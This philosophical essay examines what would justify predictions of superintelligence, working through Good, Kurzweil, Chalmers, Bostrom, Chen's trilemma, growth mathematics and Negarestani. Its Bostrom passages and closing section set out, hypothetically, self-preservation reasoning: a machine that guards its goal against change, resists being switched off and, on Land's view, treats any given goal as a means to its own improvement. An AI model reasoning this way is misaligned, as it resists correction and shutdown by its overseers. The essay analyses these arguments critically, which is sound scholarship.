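# When is speculation about future machine intelligence justified?

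## What is being predicted, and what would it take to justify it?

Since the 1960s, a small number of mathematicians, engineers and philosophers have predicted that machines will become far more intelligent than people. Such a machine is usually called a *superintelligence*, meaning a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. Many of these writers expect it to arise through an *intelligence explosion*, in which machines design better machines, which then design even better ones, so that intelligence rises fast. The *technological singularity* is the predicted point or period at which machine intelligence transforms human affairs so much that ordinary expectations no longer hold.

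Predictions about future machine intelligence are speculative because they concern things nobody has observed, and they have attracted scorn as well as followers. Critics have called the subject speculative, cultish, pseudo-scientific and a "Rapture of the Nerds", according to Amnon Eden's *The Singularity Controversy* (2016). *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, called such derision misplaced because the arguments raise real scientific and philosophical questions and the singularity would matter enormously if it ever happened. That is a decent reason to discuss the idea, but believing it requires further justification, and how much depends on the claim.

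### From Good to Bostrom

The statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an intelligence explosion. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge told a NASA symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon after. The inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that information technology grows exponentially and that humans will merge with their machines before mid-century. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers put Good's reasoning into numbered premises and concluded that superintelligence will come within a few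 centuries unless something such as a war or ban prevents it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that its arrival would probably be a catastrophe unless people prepared for it with great care.

These five agree less than they seem to. Good thought human survival depended on building the machine early, which is nearly the opposite of Bostrom's advice. Vinge expected humans to be to the new minds roughly what rabbits and chimpanzees are to humans, while Kurzweil expected the distinction between human and machine to disappear.

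### Where AI stands in December 2026

No superintelligence exists, but AI systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they help build their successors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, revised in early 2026, systems that learn from data have often gone from a tenth of human performance to better than human within a few years. Whole jobs have proved harder for AI than single tasks. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said AI would outdo radiologists within five years, but it still had not done so nearly a decade later.

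Some old forecasts can now be checked. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, and he was wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, predicted in 1996 that the singularity would come by 2021, but Chalmers notes that he later disowned both the estimate and the argument behind it. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away. Companies now use AI to help build better AI, which was pure conjecture in 1965, but whether this will lead to an intelligence explosion is still an open question.

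AI forecasts have erred in both directions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that the field has long overestimated its impact, but most predictions of the five years before the entry's revision were underestimates.

### Four claims that people run together

Vinge wrote, "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will." His reason was that automation brings such economic and military advantage that a country that forbids it merely lets another get there first. He may be right, but that is an argument about rivalry between states and firms, and findings in physics or brain science about whether superintelligent machines are possible have no bearing on it. Writers on the subject make at least four kinds of claim, and each needs its own evidence.

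The most modest prediction is that superintelligence is *possible*. Chalmers starts from the human brain, which he takes to be a machine, meaning a system of parts that obey laws. If he is right, engineers could in principle reproduce what it does, and he thinks human thinking is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits. Kurzweil adds that electronic signals can travel at close to 300 million metres per second, about three million times as fast as nerve signals, which travel at about 100. But speed alone proves little. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind running very fast would reach even one human insight in a thousand years of dog life.

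Justifying a possibility claim requires a coherent idea of what "more intelligent" means and some reason to think that no law of nature rules it out, but not a timetable or a blueprint. Opponents therefore object on matters of principle. The physicist Roger Penrose denies that any computer could emulate human thought, and the philosopher John Searle argues that even a perfect emulation of a brain might have no mind. Chalmers avoids Searle's objection by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, on the grounds that a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

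Good's argument, by contrast, is a *conditional*. If a machine surpasses humans at every intellectual activity, then it will design better machines and set off an explosion. This could be true even if nobody ever builds the first machine. Justifying it requires showing that better designers will keep producing better designs after they have used up the easy improvements. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, thinks this support is missing and writes of "undersupported growth assumptions". One reply, *Rebooting the singularity*, argues that a weak version of the hypothesis has much better arguments behind it than the strong version and is nearly as worrying for anyone concerned with safety. If that is right, refuting only the strong version leaves most of the practical worry unaddressed.

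A claim that superintelligence will *arrive by a date* needs much more justification. Kurzweil predicts the singularity in 2045, and the forecasting project AI Impacts reconstructed his reasoning in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). He puts the capacity of all living human brains at about 10²⁶ computations per second. He extrapolates that by the mid-2040s a thousand dollars will buy that much computing, and the world will spend about a trillion dollars a year on computers. A trillion dollars is a billion times a thousand dollars, so each year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains combined.

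The arithmetic works, but it doesn't justify the choice of a billion. By the same extrapolation, a single year's production matches all of humanity in the early 2030s, and AI Impacts finds it unclear why the upheaval should wait another decade or more. Kurzweil also doesn't measure whether the software will be ready when the hardware is. Anyone who offers a date has to supply a measured trend, a reason to expect it to continue, and evidence that the event will happen when the trend reaches the chosen level. An honest range, like the one Vinge gave, also helps. Chalmers, who regarded software as the main bottleneck, was vaguer than Vinge. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one-half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

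Other claims are also made about *character*, meaning what a superintelligence would want and do. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) is the best example. Its "orthogonality thesis" holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what it ultimately wants, so even a brilliant machine could have a trivial aim. Its "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents would pursue them. Suppose a machine's only aim is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Even with no love of life, it has a reason to stay in existence, because otherwise the counting may stop. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its aim.

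This reasoning rests on what it is to pursue a goal well, so a reader can follow it without observing a superintelligence. For this argument, Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. Justifying the prediction therefore takes both a sound argument about agents of that kind and evidence that the machines people build will be such agents. Bostrom's paper is mostly the argument. He limits the orthogonality claim to which minds are logically possible and leaves open how easy any of them would be to make. He also describes cases in which an agent would have good reason to change its own goals, for instance to become a partner that others can trust.

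Kurzweil's date depends heavily on the falling price of computer chips, but that trend is no evidence about what a superintelligence would want. If 2045 passes without the singularity he predicts, Bostrom's two theses will be just as plausible as before.

### Constraints on knowing and on arguing

An *epistemological constraint* is a requirement on how a claim is known. It covers the evidence for the claim, how much confidence that evidence justifies, and what would count against the claim. A farmer who says there is water under a field should be able to point to evidence, such as the wells on either side of it. Two good wells nearby justify some confidence, though not certainty, and a deep dry borehole in the middle of the field should change the farmer's mind. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper applies such a constraint when it says that the singularity hypothesis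 is an extraordinary claim and so requires extraordinary evidence.

The word "dialectical" has two largely unrelated meanings in these debates. In the argumentative sense, a *dialectical constraint* is a requirement on how a claim is defended. It covers who has the burden of proof, meaning the duty to support a claim, and whether objections are answered or merely deflected. Criminal trials have strict rules of this sort. The prosecution must prove guilt, and a prosecutor who responds to an alibi by saying that the witness dislikes the police has not yet answered it, even if the accused is guilty. Someone can know that a claim is true and still argue for it badly, so constraints on knowing a claim and constraints on defending it need separate names.

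The other sense comes from the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, who held that new concepts grow out of the failures of old ones. In this sense, a *dialectical constraint* requires anyone proposing a new concept of mind to develop it from the present concept and state which parts they are dropping and why. For example, many philosophers once assumed that every thought is conscious. Those who began to speak of unconscious beliefs and wishes kept the idea that a wish explains what a person does, but dropped the requirement of awareness because people often act on motives they sincerely deny. If they had said only that there was a kind of thought quite unlike anything their readers meant by "thought", nobody could have known what they were talking about.

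### What "not serious" can mean

A critic who calls an account of future machines "not serious" may mean that it is false, but a false prediction isn't necessarily frivolous. Good's predicted date had proved wrong by the end of the century. People who make definite predictions get some of them wrong, and those who never do have usually avoided saying anything definite.

More often, critics complain that the account is *unsupported*, as Thorstad says of the singularity hypothesis. An unsupported claim may still turn out to be true, so a critic who shows only that the evidence is thin has not ruled out the predicted event. The proper reply to this complaint is to produce better evidence or to claim less.

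Another objection is that an account is *empty*, because its main terms have no clear meaning. The philosophy blog Rationally Speaking (2009) raised it against a talk in which Chalmers spoke of AI, AI+ and AI++ and, by the blog's account, refused to define any of them. Chalmers did define them in a paper the following year, where AI++ is a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This answers the objection only if intelligence can be compared in this way, which he explicitly assumes. If "superintelligence" means nothing, then "superintelligence will arrive by 2045" makes no prediction that could be mistaken, so a critic has to choose between calling the claim empty and calling it false.

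An account can also be *impossible to argue with*, when its defenders allow no objection to count against it. Kurzweil comes close to this when he attributes researchers' doubts to "scientist's pessimism" and remarks that he himself took forty years to see what was right in front of him. Treating doubt as a symptom gives him a reason to ignore it, although the same book has a long chapter that addresses critics' objections one by one, from the difficulty of software to the complexity of the brain. Sceptics can make their own position impossible to argue with too. Kurzweil complains that wherever machines still fall short, somebody will declare that area permanently human. A sceptic who moves to a new area each time the machines catch up is no longer making a claim that could be proved wrong. Eden found something similar in critics who attack the plot of *The Terminator* and attribute it to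 authors who had taken care to reject it.

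## Does "singularity" mean anything definite?

In 2023 the philosopher Melvin Chen turned the complaint that "singularity" is an empty term into a formal argument, in a paper called *A Trilemma for the Singularitarian* in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*. He argues against people who believe that a technological singularity is likely to happen soon, and that humanity should act deliberately to make it benefit people or at least not harm them. Both beliefs depend on what "singularity" means. Chen finds no precise definition that everyone accepts, and he argues that believers face a problem whichever meaning they choose.

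His argument has four premises:

1. The concept of a technological singularity has a literal sense, a metaphorical sense, or no sense at all.
2. If it has a literal sense, it is a mathematical artefact that shows up in theory but probably never in nature.
3. If it has a metaphorical sense, the data do not settle whether the believers' hypothesis is true. (Philosophers call such a hypothesis *underdetermined*.)
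4. If it has no sense, the two beliefs are meaningless.

So the singularity is an artefact, an unsettled hypothesis or a piece of nonsense, and Chen recommends dropping the concept altogether.

Chen takes the literal sense of "singularity" to be the mathematical one. A function has a singularity where it stops giving a finite value, as 1/x does when x reaches zero. Chen's most everyday example is water going down a plughole. A rough formula gives the water's speed as a constant divided by its distance from the centre, which makes the speed infinite at the exact centre. No water moves infinitely fast, so the formula fails there, though it works further out. Chen expects any equation that predicts infinite intelligence to fail in the same way.

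In its familiar, metaphorical sense, "singularity" means a period in which technology transforms human affairs. Defenders of this sense usually point to trends such as Moore's law, by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. Chen replies that the same figures also fit an S-shaped curve that levels off. He thinks believers who give up both senses are left with pseudoscience, because nobody could show their remaining claims to be false even in principle.

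### Two kinds of growth

The trilemma relies on the difference between exponential and hyperbolic growth. A quantity A grows *exponentially* when it increases at a rate proportional to its size, or dA/dt = kA, so its doubling time is constant. Something that doubles every two years is about a thousand times larger after twenty years and about a quadrillion times larger after a century, but it is finite on any date.

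In *hyperbolic* growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the quantity. The simplest case is dA/dt = kA². Doubling A then quadruples its speed of increase, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The solution is A = 1/(k(T − t)), where T is a fixed date. As the time t approaches T, k(T − t) shrinks towards zero and A passes every finite number. In this table both quantities start at 1 and double in the first two years.

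| Years elapsed | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | no finite value |

In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated in *Doomsday* that if the human population kept growing as it had for two millennia, it would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth has slowed since the 1960s. Yakovenko (2025) re-examined the curve with data up to 2023 and got a singularity in 2030, but titled the paper *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*. As with Chen's plughole, a hyperbola can describe centuries of real growth and still be wrong about how that growth ends.

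Writers on AI often use "singularity" for both kinds of growth. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in a footnote to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that only hyperbolic growth leads to an actual singularity, although people commonly use the term for any rapid take-off.

### Infinitely many generations in four years

The best-known route to a literal singularity is the "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose that processors double in speed every two years, and that AI systems as capable as human engineers take over the job of designing them. The first new generation takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so two years of work by their own clock takes one year by everybody else's. The next generation takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on:

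2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

At the end of each cycle, the time left in the four years equals the length of the cycle just finished, so infinitely many generations fit within four years. Chalmers adds that if each generation were also 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence as well as speed would pass every finite level by the end of the fourth year.

If the series continued, the 27th cycle would last less than a second, too short to design, manufacture and install a new processor. The 61st would end before light could cross a chip three centimetres wide. Chalmers accepts that relativity and quantum mechanics rule out an endless series of this kind, and that a finite supply of energy would do so even without them. The Bekenstein bound also limits how much information a given volume with a given amount of energy can contain.

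The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points to a more mundane obstacle. If a design cycle has any minimum length, however short, only finitely many cycles can finish before a given date, so progress never reaches infinity. Even cycles that shrink towards zero may not be short enough. If they last 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their total length grows without limit, so an infinite number of them would take forever. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, found similarly that progress can't reach infinity in models where each improvement takes a fixed time to come into use, however short that time is.

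Growth could still be faster than exponential while always remaining finite, and Ord regards this as the default outcome of rapid self-improvement. For example, a quantity might grow by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on. Such growth doesn't clearly fit Chen's trilemma, because he associates the literal singularity with hyperbolic curves and the metaphorical one with exponential curves.

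### Does falling short of infinity matter?

Most defenders of the idea stopped expecting infinite growth long ago. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects it, and he compares models that predict it to models of exponential growth in biology, which describe the start of a process well but fail when a resource runs out. Bostrom concedes that his growth curve, which runs to infinity under simple assumptions about *recalcitrance* (how hard a system is to improve), would break down near the physical limits of computing.

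They answer that a process can fall well short of infinity and still be drastic. Chalmers thinks that speed and intelligence might go far beyond the human level before physics stopped them, which would be "similar enough that the name is not altogether inappropriate". He distinguishes a strict sense of "singularity", in which something becomes infinite, from a loose one, in which ever faster change has unpredictable consequences. He uses a moderate sense, Good's cycle of machines that design better machines, whether or not anything becomes infinite. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) avoids the ambiguity by using two terms. A singularity is an infinite change in finite time, which he thinks physics probably forbids. An intelligence explosion is a rapid increase in intelligence far beyond the human level, and he sees no such barrier to it. Even a finite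 process that turned the whole planet into the best computer physics allows would leave a vastly different world.

Chen calls Chalmers's position "quasi-literal" and argues that he must choose between a literal and a metaphorical reading. If Chalmers means that the halving cycles continue without end, he must admit that nobody will ever observe where they lead. If he settles for something finite, he is using a metaphor and has to face the objection about data.

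This objection is partly right. The four-year sum is exciting because it ends in infinity. A writer who uses it to impress readers and then retreats to a finite claim needs separate evidence that the cycles would keep shortening for long enough to matter. The fact that brains are far from the physical limits isn't such evidence, because there may be a lot of room for improvement but no quick way to achieve it.

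Chen's reply does not show, though, that the word has no definite meaning. A claim about very fast but finite growth isn't a metaphor. The claim that a car will go from 50 to 500 kilometres an hour within a minute describes a finite speed and is literal, though probably false. Physicists borrowed the word "current" from rivers, but statements about electric current are still literal.

The objection about data also assumes that the singularity claim has a meaning, because only a meaningful claim can lack evidence. Thorstad, who finds the singularity hypothesis undersupported, states it as the claim that AI systems will improve themselves until, within a short time, they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than an ordinary person.

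A finite claim doesn't require growth to go on forever, either. Chen's S-shaped curve would refute endless exponential growth, but a curve that rises a thousandfold in two years and then goes flat is also S-shaped, and most people would call that an explosion. Chen allows that machines with superhuman intelligence might arrive even if the concept of a singularity were nonsense. In that case, believers could stop using the word and still keep almost all of the ideas that worry or excite them.

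The finite versions need a scale, a weakness that Chen doesn't press. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. "Orders of magnitude more intelligent" therefore means little until somebody says what they are measuring. Ord also shows that on some scales a literal infinity would be harmless. A system that succeeds at 99% of its tasks averages about a hundred tasks per failure, and raising its success rate by only one percentage point, to 100%, makes that number infinite.

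### Acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence

Eden helped to edit a collection of essays for and against the singularity, whose contributors disagreed about its causes, its timescale and even whether the new minds would be machines or enhanced humans. He concluded that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century nevertheless combines three ideas. *Acceleration* is ever faster growth in some quantity, such as intelligence, economic output or computing power per dollar. *Superintelligence* is, for him, ability so high that measures such as IQ tests stop being informative. *Discontinuity* is a turning point in history after which human affairs as we know them could not continue, and beyond which people today cannot see.

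Eden traces the discontinuity to black holes, whose boundary hides the interior from outside observers. On this reading, infinity was never the main point. In a remark recorded by a colleague in 1958, the mathematician John von Neumann spoke only of "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history. This history of the term somewhat weakens Chen's literal reading, but it doesn't help with Solomonoff's version, where the infinity is part of the mathematical model.

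Eden's definition also lets people disagree about one part at a time. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence, but he rejects discontinuity because he sees no reason to think this step would matter more, on a cosmic scale, than earlier leaps in complexity. Both sides understand the claim they disagree about. Discontinuity is the hardest of the three parts to define because it combines the claim that events will change everything with the claim that forecasters can't see past a certain point. These claims are separate, since forecasters often fail to foresee quite ordinary events.

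Eden separates these hypotheses from what he calls "pulp" singularities. In *The Matrix*, machines farm human bodies for electricity, which he considers a highly unlikely use for them. In a typical film the machines hate people, whereas the careful authors worry about machines that are as indifferent to people as road builders are to an anthill. Chen's paper mixes the two kinds of material. His illustrations of the metaphorical sense include the murderous computer network from the *Terminator* films, and for the nonsense reading he cites a character in a novel who calls the singularity a "rapture of the nerds". That joke is poor evidence that Good or Chalmers was talking nonsense. But under Eden's distinction, believers also have to make claims that could turn out to be false, not just disown the films.

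### A prediction that could fail

The prediction that progress will explode once AI does AI research is vague. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues make it more definite by describing an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They admit it is tricky to say exactly what would count, but their calculations provide most of what is needed to test the prediction. They estimate that better software alone now halves the computing needed to train a system of a given ability about every 4.5 months. In their model of fully automated research, each halving takes 76% as long as the previous one, so after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as today.

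Li and colleagues calculate that the same equation reaches infinity at 19 months. One can use the model to predict month 17 without accepting its result for month 19, but the two are so close that anyone who relies on it has to explain why it should hold almost until it breaks down. Ord adds that models of this kind describe an explosion in efficiency rather than intelligence. A test based on them covers only acceleration, so Eden's other two parts need separate tests.

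With those limits, the prediction could be that within two years of AI systems taking over all AI research at a leading company, and without a large increase in that company's hardware, better software will halve the computing needed to train a system of a given ability every two weeks or faster. The prediction can't be tested until a leading company fully automates its AI research. If the halving still takes months two years after that, the prediction was wrong.

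## Must an account of future intelligence explain what intelligence is?

Researchers could test the prediction about halving times without explaining what intelligence is, because it concerns only the computing needed to train a system of a given ability. But many accounts of superintelligence also describe machines that have goals, make plans, revise themselves and sometimes deceive their makers. The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani argues in *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018) that anyone who describes machines in this way has to explain what a mind needs in order to do these things. He thinks most writers on superintelligence have skipped this step and so haven't said what they are predicting.

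His argument draws on four other philosophers. Immanuel Kant held that a mind must organise what it senses before it can experience a world. Hegel replied that the ways minds do this change through history, and that people develop them together. In the twentieth century, Wilfrid Sellars placed thinkers in a *space of reasons*, his name for the practice of giving, asking for and assessing justifications. Robert Brandom, who builds on Sellars, holds that understanding a word means knowing what follows from using it. For example, anyone who says that a ball is red must accept that it is coloured and can't also say that it is green.

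### From goals to a shared language

According to Vincent Le's *Spirit in the Crypt* (2019), a long review article on Negarestani's book, Negarestani starts from the usual assumption in stories about superintelligence that a powerful machine will be autonomous, assess and revise its values, pursue its goals in an organised way and improve itself. He objects that none of these abilities comes automatically, because each requires self-knowledge. A machine can't replace a goal with a better one unless it can represent the goal it already has. To threaten or bargain with people, it also needs some idea of what it wants from them and what they want from it.

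Self-knowledge in turn requires norms, or standards of correctness. A machine that knows its own beliefs must be able to treat one of them as mistaken, so it has to distinguish how things seem from how they are. A broken thermometer shows the wrong temperature, but it cannot treat its own reading as wrong. Negarestani thinks a mind acquires this ability from other speakers, and he illustrates this with an imaginary robot.

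Negarestani calls the robot Kanzi. Thomas Moynihan notes in his favourable review, *The Child Is the Parent of the Geist* (2019), that the name comes from a bonobo that learned to use artificial languages. At first Kanzi has only sensors, a memory and a few preferences, such as preserving itself. Negarestani puts it in a scene from the start of the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, where it senses a fuzzy grey patch approaching a black one and then hears a noise. Kanzi can anticipate the grey patch's movements and react to them, but it has no concept of a monkey, a monolith or itself.

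Negarestani then gives Kanzi the means to make sounds, along with two companions that can already talk. The companions see the scene from other positions and sometimes contradict Kanzi's impressions. If the grey patch seems to vanish, for example, they can tell Kanzi that it has moved behind the black one. Kanzi gradually learns to describe its impressions in a shared language and to treat some of those impressions as false.

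Labels for impressions aren't enough, however. An animal's alarm call may signal a predator without indicating its kind or exact location. Speakers can combine words to report that the grey thing was over there and is now next to the monolith, and their listeners can challenge the report or draw conclusions from it. Once Kanzi can take part in this, it has what Negarestani calls *sapience*, or rational thought. His 2014 e-flux essay *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I* distinguishes this from *sentience*, which he regards as a biological capacity. In his view, norms and language are what make something a goal or a plan, so an account of goals and plans that omits them is incomplete.

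The step from norms to a shared language is the hardest to defend. Kanzi's story shows how a robot could learn from others to distinguish how things seem from how they are, but it doesn't show that the robot could learn this only from others. A solitary robot might notice that its camera and touch sensor disagree, or that events don't match its forecast, and correct the faulty signal. Negarestani could answer that correcting a signal is not the same as judging a claim to be false. He would then have to explain how judgements arise from signals and sounds. *Stupidity & Geist* (2019), a review on the website Triple Ampersand, lists this among the questions the book leaves open. The reviewer is also impressed by *predictive processing*, a theory on which the brain perceives by predicting its input and reducing its errors, much as the solitary robot does. Experiments support this account of perception,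 though the reviewer finds gaps in how both theories explain reasoning.

Even if every step of the argument holds, some forecasts don't require an explanation of what intelligence is. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses without knowing what the Moon was, because they had centuries of records. Someone who predicts next year's scores on a programming test can also rely on earlier scores. But nobody has a record of a superintelligence revising its goals, so anyone who describes such behaviour must rely on some idea of what having and revising a goal involves. Negarestani's demand is therefore reasonable for claims about a machine's character but excessive for claims about how well machines will perform particular tasks.

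### Which parts of the human mind to keep

Negarestani blames much loose talk about superintelligence on the *flat picture* of function, in which a mind is information processing and nothing more specific. He complains that anything could then have a mind, even a rock or a piece of Swiss cheese. Unlimited intelligence also becomes easy to imagine, because it only requires more processing.

Discussing the book with his editor, Mackay, at its launch in 2018, Negarestani compared questions about the mind to questions about a metal beam. Hardness means different things for the whole beam, for its crystals and at the scale of nanometres, so an engineer always wants to know which scale a question concerns. Someone who hears that a machine will be a million times more intelligent than a person should ask a similar question about intelligence.

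The charge fits Kurzweil better than Bostrom. Kurzweil compares brains with computers by counting computations per second, but we can learn little from that count about how a mind organises them. Bostrom's definition of intelligence already excludes rocks and cheese because they can't plan.

Negarestani uses the term *hard parochialism* for defining the human mind by features it merely happens to have. This can lead to opposite mistakes. Pessimists conclude that no machine could have a mind, because it would lack some uniquely human feature. Optimists choose a feature that is common in nature, such as predicting from past experience, and conclude that a machine with enough of it will have a mind. Negarestani finds the same fault in *antihumanists*, who hope that machines will leave humanity behind. They differ from admirers of the human mind mainly in wanting to get rid of it, since they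 too treat it as a fixed object.

His alternative comes from Hegel, who distinguished rejecting something entirely from rejecting a specific part of it for a stated reason. Hegelians call the second *determinate negation*, and the Hegelian dialectical constraint requires it of anyone who proposes a new concept of mind.

Human memory is an example. People forget most of what they read and can keep only a handful of items in mind at once. Suppose somebody proposes a mind that remembers every page and can follow a proof of ten thousand steps without losing its place. The proposal drops the human limits because they come from the human brain and aren't needed to justify a claim. The proposed mind can still justify its claims, since it can explain why it accepts the proof and will withdraw the conclusion if someone finds a bad step.

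Readers can work out what such a mind would be like. For instance, it would have to keep track of which old beliefs it had withdrawn, or its errors would accumulate along with its knowledge. Readers can't draw such conclusions from a proposal for "a mind with nothing human about it." If the proposal adds that the mind will seek power or plot against its makers, it gives the mind human features again without justifying them.

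Determinate negation doesn't require the human mind to stay as it is now. Negarestani mocks the idea of asking a general AI to make coffee that tastes good to people, because human taste is an accident of human experience. In *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II*, he allowed that repeated revision might produce something with little or no resemblance to the humanity that began it. But he holds that people should be able to say at each stage what they are changing and why.

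### Is prediction from past cases enough?

Le reports that an appendix to *Intelligence and Spirit* criticizes Bostrom and Yudkowsky, whom Negarestani reads as modelling superintelligence on an ideal Bayesian predictor. Such a predictor starts with degrees of belief in various hypotheses and adjusts them as evidence comes in. Negarestani argues that no such system could be generally intelligent by *induction* (inference from observed cases to unobserved ones) alone.

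The oldest part of the argument comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who argued that past regularities don't guarantee that the future will be similar. It is circular to reply that the future has always resembled the past so far. Negarestani adds a puzzle from Bertrand Russell. If the whole universe had come into existence five minutes ago, complete with false memories, everything would look just as it does now. So a system that learns only by induction must also assume that its records of the past are accurate.

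The American philosopher Nelson Goodman found a different problem in the 1950s. A thing is "grue" if people first examine it before 2030 and it is green, or if they don't and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the data equally well, but they predict different colors for an emerald first examined in 2031. To choose between them, a predictor must prefer some categories to others for reasons outside the data.

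In 1963 Hilary Putnam showed that every mechanical method of prediction fails to learn some pattern that follows an exact rule. Suppose a program reads a string of 0s and 1s and predicts the next digit. Someone runs the program and each time adds the opposite of its prediction to the string. The program is wrong every time, even though the string follows an exact rule that a second program could use to predict it perfectly.

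A believer in induction might say that the predictor should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Negarestani accepts this as a practical rule, but he points out that a false theory is sometimes simpler than the true one. He concludes that general intelligence must combine induction with other methods of inquiry.

His conclusion is plausible, but the arguments don't support it equally. Hume's problem concerns whether anyone can justify induction, not whether induction works. People rely on induction constantly without a justification that would satisfy Hume, and nobody concludes from this that people lack intelligence. Goodman's puzzle is more relevant because it shows that a successful predictor needs something besides data. But every real learning system has that, since its designers choose its structure and training method.

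Putnam's result is too general for Negarestani's purposes, because it applies to any fixed program, whether it works by induction, deduction or conversation. According to *Stupidity & Geist*, Negarestani describes language as a kind of computation. If he is right, a community of talking robots that agreed on one prediction a day would also get every prediction wrong on some string. He could reply that a community keeps admitting new speakers and methods, but a learning machine can also take in new material.

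The argument refutes the view that intelligence is only induction. Bostrom's definition includes planning and choosing means to an end as well as prediction, and his claims about what a superintelligence would want don't depend on how it forms its beliefs, so Negarestani would need a separate argument against those claims.

### Would a machine that reasons be safe?

Negarestani argues that a mind in the space of reasons can revise its goals in discussion with others. He infers that whatever ideals a machine with such a mind has "will necessarily be susceptible to the self-correcting propensities of reason". Le takes this to mean that nobody needs to fear a malevolent general AI. Moynihan similarly thinks that fears of a "maximizer", such as a machine that turns everything into paperclips, come from treating intelligence as mere skill at choosing means to an end.

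But a mind can be open to correction without being corrected. Many people understand the case against cruelty and remain cruel all their lives. Denying that a maximizer is intelligent doesn't help either. If Bostrom's sand-counting machine plans well enough to stop people from switching it off, they have the same problem whatever they call it. Negarestani could point out that outwitting people requires understanding them, which takes far more than counting, but con artists understand their victims' reasons without caring about them.

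*Reza Negarestani's Intelligence and Spirit*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the book doesn't engage with arguments about alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The book is therefore an incomplete answer to Bostrom's worry. It gives a reason to think that some machines could change their goals in response to a good argument, but no reason to expect people to build only such machines.

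### Nick Land's replies

The British philosopher Nick Land expects capitalism to produce an artificial superintelligence beyond human comprehension, and he welcomes it. Negarestani thinks nobody has properly described that kind of mind. Land's work inspired Negarestani's first book, *Cyclonopedia*, and Le reads *Intelligence and Spirit* as an extended attack on Land, although it never names him. Le finds Land's replies in *Crypto-Current*, a book about Bitcoin that Land began publishing on his blog in 2018.

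Land denies that intelligence requires giving reasons, and he uses Bitcoin as evidence. Digital money is easy to copy, so something must stop people from spending the same coin twice. Banks do this with records that customers have to trust. Bitcoin uses a public ledger, copied across many computers, which compete to extend it by solving mathematical puzzles. The network rejects duplicate payments automatically, without anyone discussing whether a payment is genuine. Land thinks this process separates the true from the false better than people can, because it leaves no room for bias or corruption. Le concludes that Negarestani is the parochial one, because he mistakes human intelligence for the only kind.

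Bitcoin is a poor example. Its ledger is used to settle one narrow question under rules that people wrote, and people had to intervene when those rules failed. In August 2010 somebody exploited a programming error to create more than 184 billion bitcoins, although the system is supposed to contain no more than 21 million. The new coins were recorded in the ledger, and they disappeared only because developers corrected the error and enough users agreed to run the new software.

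Land has a stronger argument in *connectionism*, the view that complex behaviour can arise from many simple linked units without explicit symbols or rules. Modern AI systems are networks of this kind. Le also uses Negarestani's own conclusion about induction against him. If general intelligence combines several methods, then different combinations may be possible, and language may not be central to all of them. For this reply to work, Land only has to show that Negarestani hasn't ruled out a mind without language, and the gap in Kanzi's story suggests that Negarestani hasn't. David Roden, another target of the book, defends a related possibility under the name of posthumanism.

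Land also argues that every agent must pursue intelligence, whatever its other goals, because it needs intelligence to achieve anything. He infers that every agent really wants intelligence, and that a machine able to reflect on itself would treat any goal people gave it as a means to its own improvement. Negarestani replied in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), an essay on Triple Ampersand, that he needs oxygen to write, but it doesn't follow that he really wants oxygen and not writing.

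That answer is correct, and Bostrom would agree with it. His instrumental convergence thesis starts from much the same observation as Land's argument but leaves the final goal in place. His sand-counting machine has a reason to become more intelligent only as long as that improves the count.

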